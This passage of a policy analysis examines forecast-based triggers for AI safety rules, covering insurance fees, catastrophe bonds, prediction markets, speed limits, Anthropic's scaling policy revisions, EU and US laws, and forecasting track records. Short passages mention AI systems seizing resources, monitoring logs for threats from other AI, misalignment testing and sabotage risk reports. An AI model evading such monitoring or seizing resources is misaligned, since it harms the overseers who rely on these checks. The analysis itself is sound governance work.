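A regulator could avoid choosing a threshold by making companies pay in proportion to the forecast risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme with a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and the probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. If a training run carried a 0.4% chance of a $500 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $2 billion, rising to $4 billion if the chance were 0.8%. Small changes in the forecast would then make small changes to the fee, whereas under a threshold they could start or stop a pause.

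Paying experts for accuracy is difficult when the disaster may never happen. Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts put the risk above 1%, but the group expected only 15% to do so, the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, experts who expect most others to be honest do best by being honest too. The method rewards honesty and effort, but honest experts can all be wrong about an unprecedented event. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

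AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the AI company pays them a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the damages. A regulator could make such bonds a condition of a licence. The payout trigger is an observed event, such as a court judgment or an AI system gaining control of resources above a set limit, but the yearly return depends on investors' forecast of how likely that event is.

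That return can't be read directly as a probability. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year and adds a premium of four to six times that amount, because investors want extra compensation for risks that nobody can model well. The company would therefore pay 10–14% a year, five to seven times the expected loss. The fund would also start small, at $350–500 million if five companies each paid about $10 million a year. Investors can't lose more than they put in, so the price would reveal little about whether a disaster might cost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

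### Subsidized prediction markets

Prediction markets are another possible source of probabilities. Abaluck's evaluators would consider public market prices, and AI companies could give employees money to trade on internal markets. But there are few useful public markets on AI. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) complain in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that the existing ones cover coarse questions, such as which company will have the best model at the end of June.

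Under one proposal, AI companies, other large technology companies and philanthropists would pay for better prediction markets. Some contracts would cover employment and wages in particular US occupations one, two and five years ahead, and others would cover AI capabilities. Prices that implied rapid gains in capability but little change in employment would show that traders expect AI to affect jobs slowly.

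Under this proposal, a student could consult the prices before choosing a degree, and a government could consult them before designing a retraining programme, but no price would oblige anyone to act. To turn a price into a trigger, a regulator would have to add a probability level, a required action and a condition for lifting that requirement.

Fradkin and colleagues give four tests of a good contract. They illustrate the tests with a bad contract, on whether AI will have caused Cheerios sales to double by 2030. It can't be settled because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. The table shows how the tests apply to one of their employment contracts and to the GPT-7 contract.

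| Test | What it requires | Employment in a US occupation | Biological disaster involving GPT-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | People can check the outcome objectively | Passes; the government publishes the figure | Doubtful; someone must judge what GPT-7 contributed |
| Stability | The source keeps measuring the outcome in the same way | Passes | Doubtful; the contract names nobody to make the judgement |
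| Robustness to gaming | The outcome is too large for a trader to move | Passes | Mostly passes, though OpenAI can void the contract by adding safeguards |
| Attention | Enough people care to trade | Has failed so far, for reasons they think are fixable | Unknown |

The GPT-7 contract is the hardest to verify because it includes a causal claim. Investigators of an attack might have the attackers' conversations with the model as evidence, but the investigation could still take years.

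Markets on distant events attract few traders because they tie up money for a long time. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 in five years if the event happens, and a trader is confident that the real chance is 25%. The expected gain is 25% over five years, or about 4.6% a year. If government bonds pay 4%, the trader has little reason to take the risk, and the price may stay wrong. If the contract paid out next month, the trader would have the same expected gain of 25% without the long wait.

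Some people trade to protect themselves against a loss rather than for profit, but Fradkin and colleagues find that companies have not yet created enough demand for protection against AI's effects on the labour market. When there are few traders, large trades move the price, which keeps other traders away. A sponsor could break this cycle by paying people who post competitive offers to buy and sell, but nobody knows how much sponsorship would be enough. One trader commented under the proposal that a few big sponsors with similar views could also produce a price that implies confidence but contains no new information. That would be a serious defect if the price were used to decide whether a company must stop.

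### A cap on the speed of progress

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a technology that is either good or dangerous, though nobody knows which. In each period, a company decides how far to scale it up and can't scale it back down. The further it scales, the more society gains if the technology is good or loses if it is dangerous. The company and the regulator can learn by scaling up and seeing what happens, which is risky, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know things that the regulator doesn't. It also takes more risk than society would want, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the losses.

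The regulator can use taxes, limits or any mixture of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, of these policies, an adaptive speed limit does best for society in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much risk it is willing to take. At each date the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it has learned, and forbids the company to go further. The company pays no tax below the cap and is free to go slower. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stop rising after bad news.

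A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose that if the next step in scaling is taken, society would gain 10 if the technology is good and lose 10 if it is dangerous, while the company would gain 10 or lose only 2. Society wants to take the step if the chance that the technology is good is above one half, but the company wants to take it if the chance is above one sixth. The cap stops the company from going too fast. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it must have private information that puts the chance below one sixth. Society is then better off waiting too, so the regulator benefits from the company's information without having to obtain it.

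According to a second theorem, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has this worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through.

A speed limit depends less on forecasts than a trigger does. The regulator needs an estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous and some idea of what it would learn by waiting, but it can correct both at the next date, and it doesn't have to predict when a danger will arrive. If the estimate is too optimistic, the current cap still limits the company until then, whereas a forecast trigger that fails to fire doesn't restrict the company at all.

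A limit on the pace of progress would also make safety margins depend less on guesswork. Safeguards that take nine months to build need a 5.7-fold margin at the recent pace. If a rule allowed at most one doubling every nine months, a twofold margin would be enough, whatever pace forecasters expected.

Enforcing such a rule would be hard. A regulator can measure the computing power used in training far more easily than the resulting capability, and better methods raise capability without more computing power. The regulator would therefore still have to forecast how fast methods will improve. The model also includes only one company, so it doesn't cover rivals in countries without a speed limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to monitor them, and they think AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy. Abaluck cites their work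 and would base the speed limits on forecast risk, so the limits would again depend on the evaluators' accuracy.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes "pacing", which is similar to the speed limit but milder. Policymakers would specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. After that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. A false alarm would do less harm than under Abaluck's pause, because the companies could keep working. The paper still describes the net benefit as uncertain, partly because a government might implement the policy badly.

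## Do company policies and laws already use forecasts?

Several AI companies and the European Union already use forecasts in their safety rules, mostly to prompt preparation. A few rules require safeguards based on a forecast. Anthropic applied one of these in November 2026, when it declared a threshold met because of what it expected from future models. By then, it had rewritten the policy so that meeting the threshold no longer implied a pause.

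### Europe's forecasting duty

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires each company that signs to write a framework that divides the main risks into tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. Measure 1.1 also requires the company to forecast, for each of these risks, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

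Suppose a company's best model has reached the second of four tiers for biological weapons. The company must estimate when it will have a model beyond that tier, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may give a range of dates, such as mid-2027 to late 2028, or a probability distribution, such as a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028. The code accepts either, but only the probability distribution can be given a Brier score.

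The estimate does not trigger any safeguards, because the code ties them to reaching a tier. A company that estimates a 90% chance of reaching the next tier within six months must put the same safeguards in place today as one that estimates a 10% chance. But the first company would find it hard to explain to the regulator why it had not started preparing.

Companies may base their estimates on surveys and combined forecasts produced with other developers. In March 2026 a taskforce of signatories discussed pooling anonymised forecasts across the industry. Pooling could cancel out some individual errors, and a company could contribute without showing rivals its plans. However, an average date means little if each company defines its tiers differently, and nobody can hold a company to an anonymous estimate. The experts who chaired the drafting also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would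 have these duties, so members might be able to guess which company made which forecast.

The regulator also needs staff who can question the estimates. When the Commission published the code, the same chairs warned that nobody at its AI Office was responsible for following trends in frontier AI, and recommended a foresight unit staffed with technical experts.

The AI Act contains a simpler forward-looking rule. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company can calculate before training starts when it will pass this threshold. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will pass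 it after about 14 days. The code then requires the company to have confirmed its framework no later than four weeks after the notification.

This forecast is easy to make because the company decides how much computing power it uses. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, although the law's strictest duties were meant for only the most advanced ones.

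Companies have made looser predictions in public. In February 2025 Anthropic said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, and it applied them when it released that model three months later. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level of biological capability. Neither company gave a number or a date, so the predictions could not have worked as triggers.

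### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has come closer to a real forecast trigger, although it began with a safety margin. In October 2024, the company dropped the sixfold margin in its first policy because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) instead required staff to make informal forecasts after each full round of tests, including forecasts of how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk.

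Version 2.2 gave forecasts a stronger role in its highest threshold for AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic defined this as the case in which it had "observed or projected" that the world's most capable model would gain as much effective compute in one year as it had gained in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average yearly gain by multiplying three factors:

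- growth in the computing power used for training: 4.2-fold
- more efficient algorithms: 2.8-fold
- improvements made after the main training: 3-fold

Together these give about 35-fold growth a year. Two such years give 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

If Anthropic projected growth that fast, it would need at least enough security to stop foreign governments from stealing the model's weights. It also expected to require a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to stop if those safeguards were not ready. The policy spelled out such a pause for a lower level of security. If a model needed that level and Anthropic could not yet provide it, Anthropic would not train an equally or more capable model until it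 could.

The definition was flawed because a more than hundredfold increase in training compute in a year would have met the numerical test even if it came from spending on chips and AI had contributed nothing to the research. Anthropic's later versions tried to separate growth caused by AI from growth caused by spending.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1, from April, specified the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, doubling the overall speed of progress requires finding better methods about two to three times as fast. Because researchers also need computing power for experiments,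 in a simple model their own work must speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. A threshold based on doubled productivity would therefore be reached much earlier than one based on doubled progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress has dramatically accelerated. The second applies if:

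- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate
- it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to still faster progress

The normal rate here is the faster of two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. If normal progress is a ninefold gain in effective compute a year, doubled progress is an 81-fold gain a year.

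Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but they keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, but this does not meet the threshold because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic added this clarification because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and have AI systems search those logs for threats from staff or other AI systems. It also plans to test its models systematically for misaligned behaviour, and to find jailbreaks more effectively than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It would publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them. These measures could be valuable, but Anthropic can carry out all of them without slowing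 down.

### Why the policy no longer implies a pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every leading developer does, and a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still recommends, in the industry column of its table, security roughly strong enough to resist the most capable governments, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

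The earlier promise always had an exception, which version 3 made the normal case. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk for the world.

If crossing a threshold would halt a company's business, its managers have a strong reason not to declare it crossed. The evidence is usually ambiguous, so they can ask for another test or read the definition more narrowly without lying outright. A company that faces only extra logging and an outside review can admit the crossing early without much harm to its business. But softening the consequences to encourage honesty also reduces the protection that a declaration brings.

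GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. That concern seems right to me, at least for triggers, because a voluntary pause that depends on rivals gets weaker each time a rival softens its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, and both depend on forecasts about other companies. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It would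 then wait until its own protection matched theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and can't make that argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

A "marginal-risk" clause allows a company to proceed because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. At a July 2026 meeting described in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the European AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument.

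### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, four months after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the filing, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

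The observed evidence was very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version of that report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

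METR put the recent speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, a range too wide for measurement to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Relying on an expectation allowed Anthropic to act without resolving the dispute. It could also act sooner, because a benchmark score reflects research that a company finished months earlier. Anthropic had acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

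The clause is incomplete as a forecast trigger, though. Anthropic defines the event and the action, and also makes the forecast. But the clause gives no probability level, so "expect" could mean 51% or 90%. It also doesn't limit how far ahead the doubling may be or set a condition for lifting the measures.

Outsiders won't be able to check whether the forecast was right either. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would score but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

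The case somewhat supports the argument about honesty, because Anthropic declared a threshold met when doing so had fairly minor consequences for the company. But it is only one case, and Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose, since securities law penalises companies that leave important facts out of a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests that the share sale may have prompted the disclosure more than the safety policy did.

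### When nobody can rule a capability out

A company can act because it cannot rule out that a model is already dangerous, which is a middle course between waiting for proof and acting on a forecast. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this. After full testing, the company had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic expected this might require stricter safeguards for a long time before any model was demonstrably close to the threshold.

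This rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring safeguards unless a company can rule the danger out. Suppose that tests leave a 15% chance that a model can guide a novice to a biological weapon. The company must then add safeguards, which it would not do if it were waiting for proof. That probability is about what the model can do now, so better tests could in principle settle it. The rule is also partly a forecast, because Anthropic allowed a safety margin in case thieves stole a model and improved it in the months after testing.

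Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having "High" capability although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company published the probability below which it would have considered the danger ruled out. A company that required a probability below 1% could describe its decision in the same words as one that accepted 10%.

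The rule becomes less informative as models improve, because the company can eventually rule out very little. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, its lower threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Comparing two models is much easier, and Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

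### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds. The higher is a "critical capability level", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The lower is an alert threshold, set so that a model should reach it before that model or a successor reaches the critical level between two rounds of tests. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. It thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

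Google observed a test result that mattered because of what it implied about the next model. A false alarm would have done Google little harm, since the alert prompted preparation and did not block a release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached that checkpoint.

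OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had a more direct forecast trigger. It required tighter security if a model reached a "high" level of risk or OpenAI forecast that it would. If OpenAI forecast a "critical" level, it had to have enough safeguards ready by the time the model reached that level. The draft didn't specify how likely or how soon the forecast risk had to be. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. These requirements depend mainly on observed capabilities, although OpenAI can still use forecasts to decide which unfinished models to examine.

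### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is forward-looking mainly in its definitions. It covers developers who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so a company can fall under the law before training is complete. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Large developers must assess these risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. The law does not require developers to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive, or set a probability at which they must act.

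A law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it could make a voluntary forecast trigger binding. If a company put such a trigger in its framework, ignoring it could bring a fine. Anthropic handles its duties under such laws in separate compliance documents, so the "observe or expect" clause in its scaling policy may not be enforceable in this way. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

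### The rules side by side

| Rule | Forward-looking wording | Who forecasts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Measure 1.1 | When the company foresees a model above the highest risk tier reached so far | The company, which may use pooled forecasts | The estimate goes into its framework; no safeguard is due until a model reaches the tier |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | It becomes known that a model will meet the compute threshold | The company | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |
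| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "Observed or projected" growth in effective compute of about 1,000-fold in a year | Anthropic | Security against theft by governments, at minimum; an implied pause if it isn't ready |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress | Anthropic | Security research, logging, alignment tests and outside review; no automatic pause |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, when in the lead | It has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and no competitor soon will | Anthropic | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
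| Google DeepMind, alert threshold | A model may reach the critical level before the next tests | Google DeepMind | Faster work on safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | A model is forecast to reach "high" or "critical" risk | OpenAI | Tighter security; for "critical", safeguards ready by the time the model gets there |
| California, SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" risk; computing power the developer intends to use | The developer | Risk assessments and a published framework that large developers must follow |

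## How accurate are forecasts of AI capabilities and risks?

Forecasters have predicted AI test scores a year ahead fairly well, but they have done worse at predicting when AI becomes dangerous. Models passed a hard virology test years earlier than forecasters expected, and forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Forecasters have no track record on catastrophes that have never happened.

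### A survey about OpenAI's own risk levels

The most relevant evidence is a survey of predictions for 2025 by AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress. Its 421 respondents predicted scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) and whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models, which is the kind of event a forecast trigger could use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

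| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

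The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents expected the tasks to be hard and ignored the trend in the scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest that their models were good at hacking.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. If the survey had closed a few weeks earlier, its forecast would have been much less accurate.

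The forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were less impressive.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

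The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three questions are too few to judge any forecaster, and most of the error comes from the 30% forecast for chemical and biological weapons.

Whether 30% was a bad forecast depends on what it was for. It would have set off a 20% trigger, like the one in the invented commitment for the weapons adviser, before OpenAI raised the level, but it would not have set off a 50% trigger. However, all four forecasts in the table were above 20%, so the lower trigger would have required safeguards in every category and would not have helped OpenAI choose between them.

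Many respondents doubted that models could help an expert develop a truly new kind of weapon, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. However, a model could also reach the "High" level by giving meaningfully better help to people with only basic training, which respondents didn't expect. OpenAI's decision to rate ChatGPT agent "High" as a precaution also affected the outcome, and the laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit from AI. Someone who had judged the models' abilities correctly could therefore still have got this question wrong.

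Benchmark scores are usually easier to forecast than risk levels. Testers count correct answers on a set of tasks, past scores form a trend, and companies work hard to raise their scores. A risk level has no comparable trend, and it goes up when a company's staff decide that the evidence is strong enough. The company can also drop the scale, as OpenAI did for persuasion in April 2025. It is therefore safer to tie a commitment to an event that an outsider measures.

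Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world were poor too. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Over a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the benchmarks, which is close to good calibration, but only 58% did on revenue.

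Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not an elite panel. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and that half predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected such machines later. A company and its critics might therefore disagree about the 2030s and still accept the same panel's one-year forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to repeat the exercise for this year, but most of those forecasts can't be scored until the year is over.

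### Biology: wrong in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a similar failure to foresee AI progress in biology. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

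The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts synthesize influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A regulator could use these estimates to choose a safeguard, if the experts meant them seriously.

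A later survey raises doubts about that. After o3's result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a slightly broader version of the same risk in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was again 0.3%, although AI had now passed the test that the earlier panel had expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members, and people may have concluded that the test mattered less than it had seemed to. Either way, a trigger set at 0.8% would have been met under the earlier conditional forecast but not under the new one.

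The later survey also included forecasts for the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This directly tests the hypothetical commitment, which is triggered by a 20% chance that at least 15% of the novices with AI succeed and that their success rate is at least twice that of the internet-only group. The full panel's median forecasts meet both conditions, and the superforecasters' medians are right at the thresholds, so either group would very probably have put the chance above 20%. The developer would have had to add its safeguards, and the trial results would then have fallen well below what the commitment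 specified.

Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate, though the groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. The virologists may have underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner. Forecasters evidently couldn't judge how much a novice would benefit from a model's answers just by knowing how well it answers questions about laboratory work. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

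### Forecasts several years ahead

Some triggers need more than a year's warning, and forecasts that far ahead have tended to underestimate AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions resolved so far.

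Four of these outcomes were about AI. Language models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks, and in July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold alone, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%, so neither group's forecast would have triggered a commitment with a 20% threshold.

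Participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Correcting for a general tendency to underestimate new technology would therefore not have helped.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, and even the median did not beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

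The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026).

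An event with a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2040 could happen early, but if the yearly chance were constant, the chance of it happening by November 2026 would be only about 7%. Most people who expect AI to improve would have given the early years an even lower chance. This is only one question, but the announcement is consistent with the tournament's results.

Murphy and colleagues also find that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median could therefore shift a good deal if the organizers invited different people, which matters if a company's obligation to act depends on it. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* added near-term forecasts of METR's time horizons. These should allow the panel's accuracy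 to be checked sooner than questions about 2040 would.

### Extending the trend

If simple trends forecast as well as panels, a trigger could use a trend directly. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months.

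The doubling time soon shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025. By November 2026, the estimate had fallen to 3.6 months and the best public models had reached about 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The seven-month trend from March 2025 would have predicted about 7 hours.

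Suppose that in March 2025 a company had decided it would need stronger safeguards once models reached 24 hours, and that the safeguards would take nine months to build. Going from 1 hour to 24 takes about 4.6 doublings, or 32 months at the old pace, so the company would have expected to need the safeguards in November 2027 and planned to start work in February 2027. Public models passed 24 hours by November 2026, before that work would have begun.

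The company would have done better if it had updated its forecast. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The table shows what the company would have done with that information.

| Forecast | Work starts | Safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 forecast, never updated | February 2027 | November 2027 |
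| New starting point from November 2025, old seven-month doubling | June 2026 | March 2027 |
| New starting point, and the 135-day doubling measured that August | January 2026 | October 2026 |

The company would have had its safeguards ready around the time it needed them only if it had used the last forecast. A trend can therefore work as a trigger if someone re-estimates the pace every few months, but a date fixed in advance would have failed within two years.

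Re-estimating the growth rate doesn't show when it will next change. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025, but progress fell well short. *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that the tenfold yearly growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is the same rate, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

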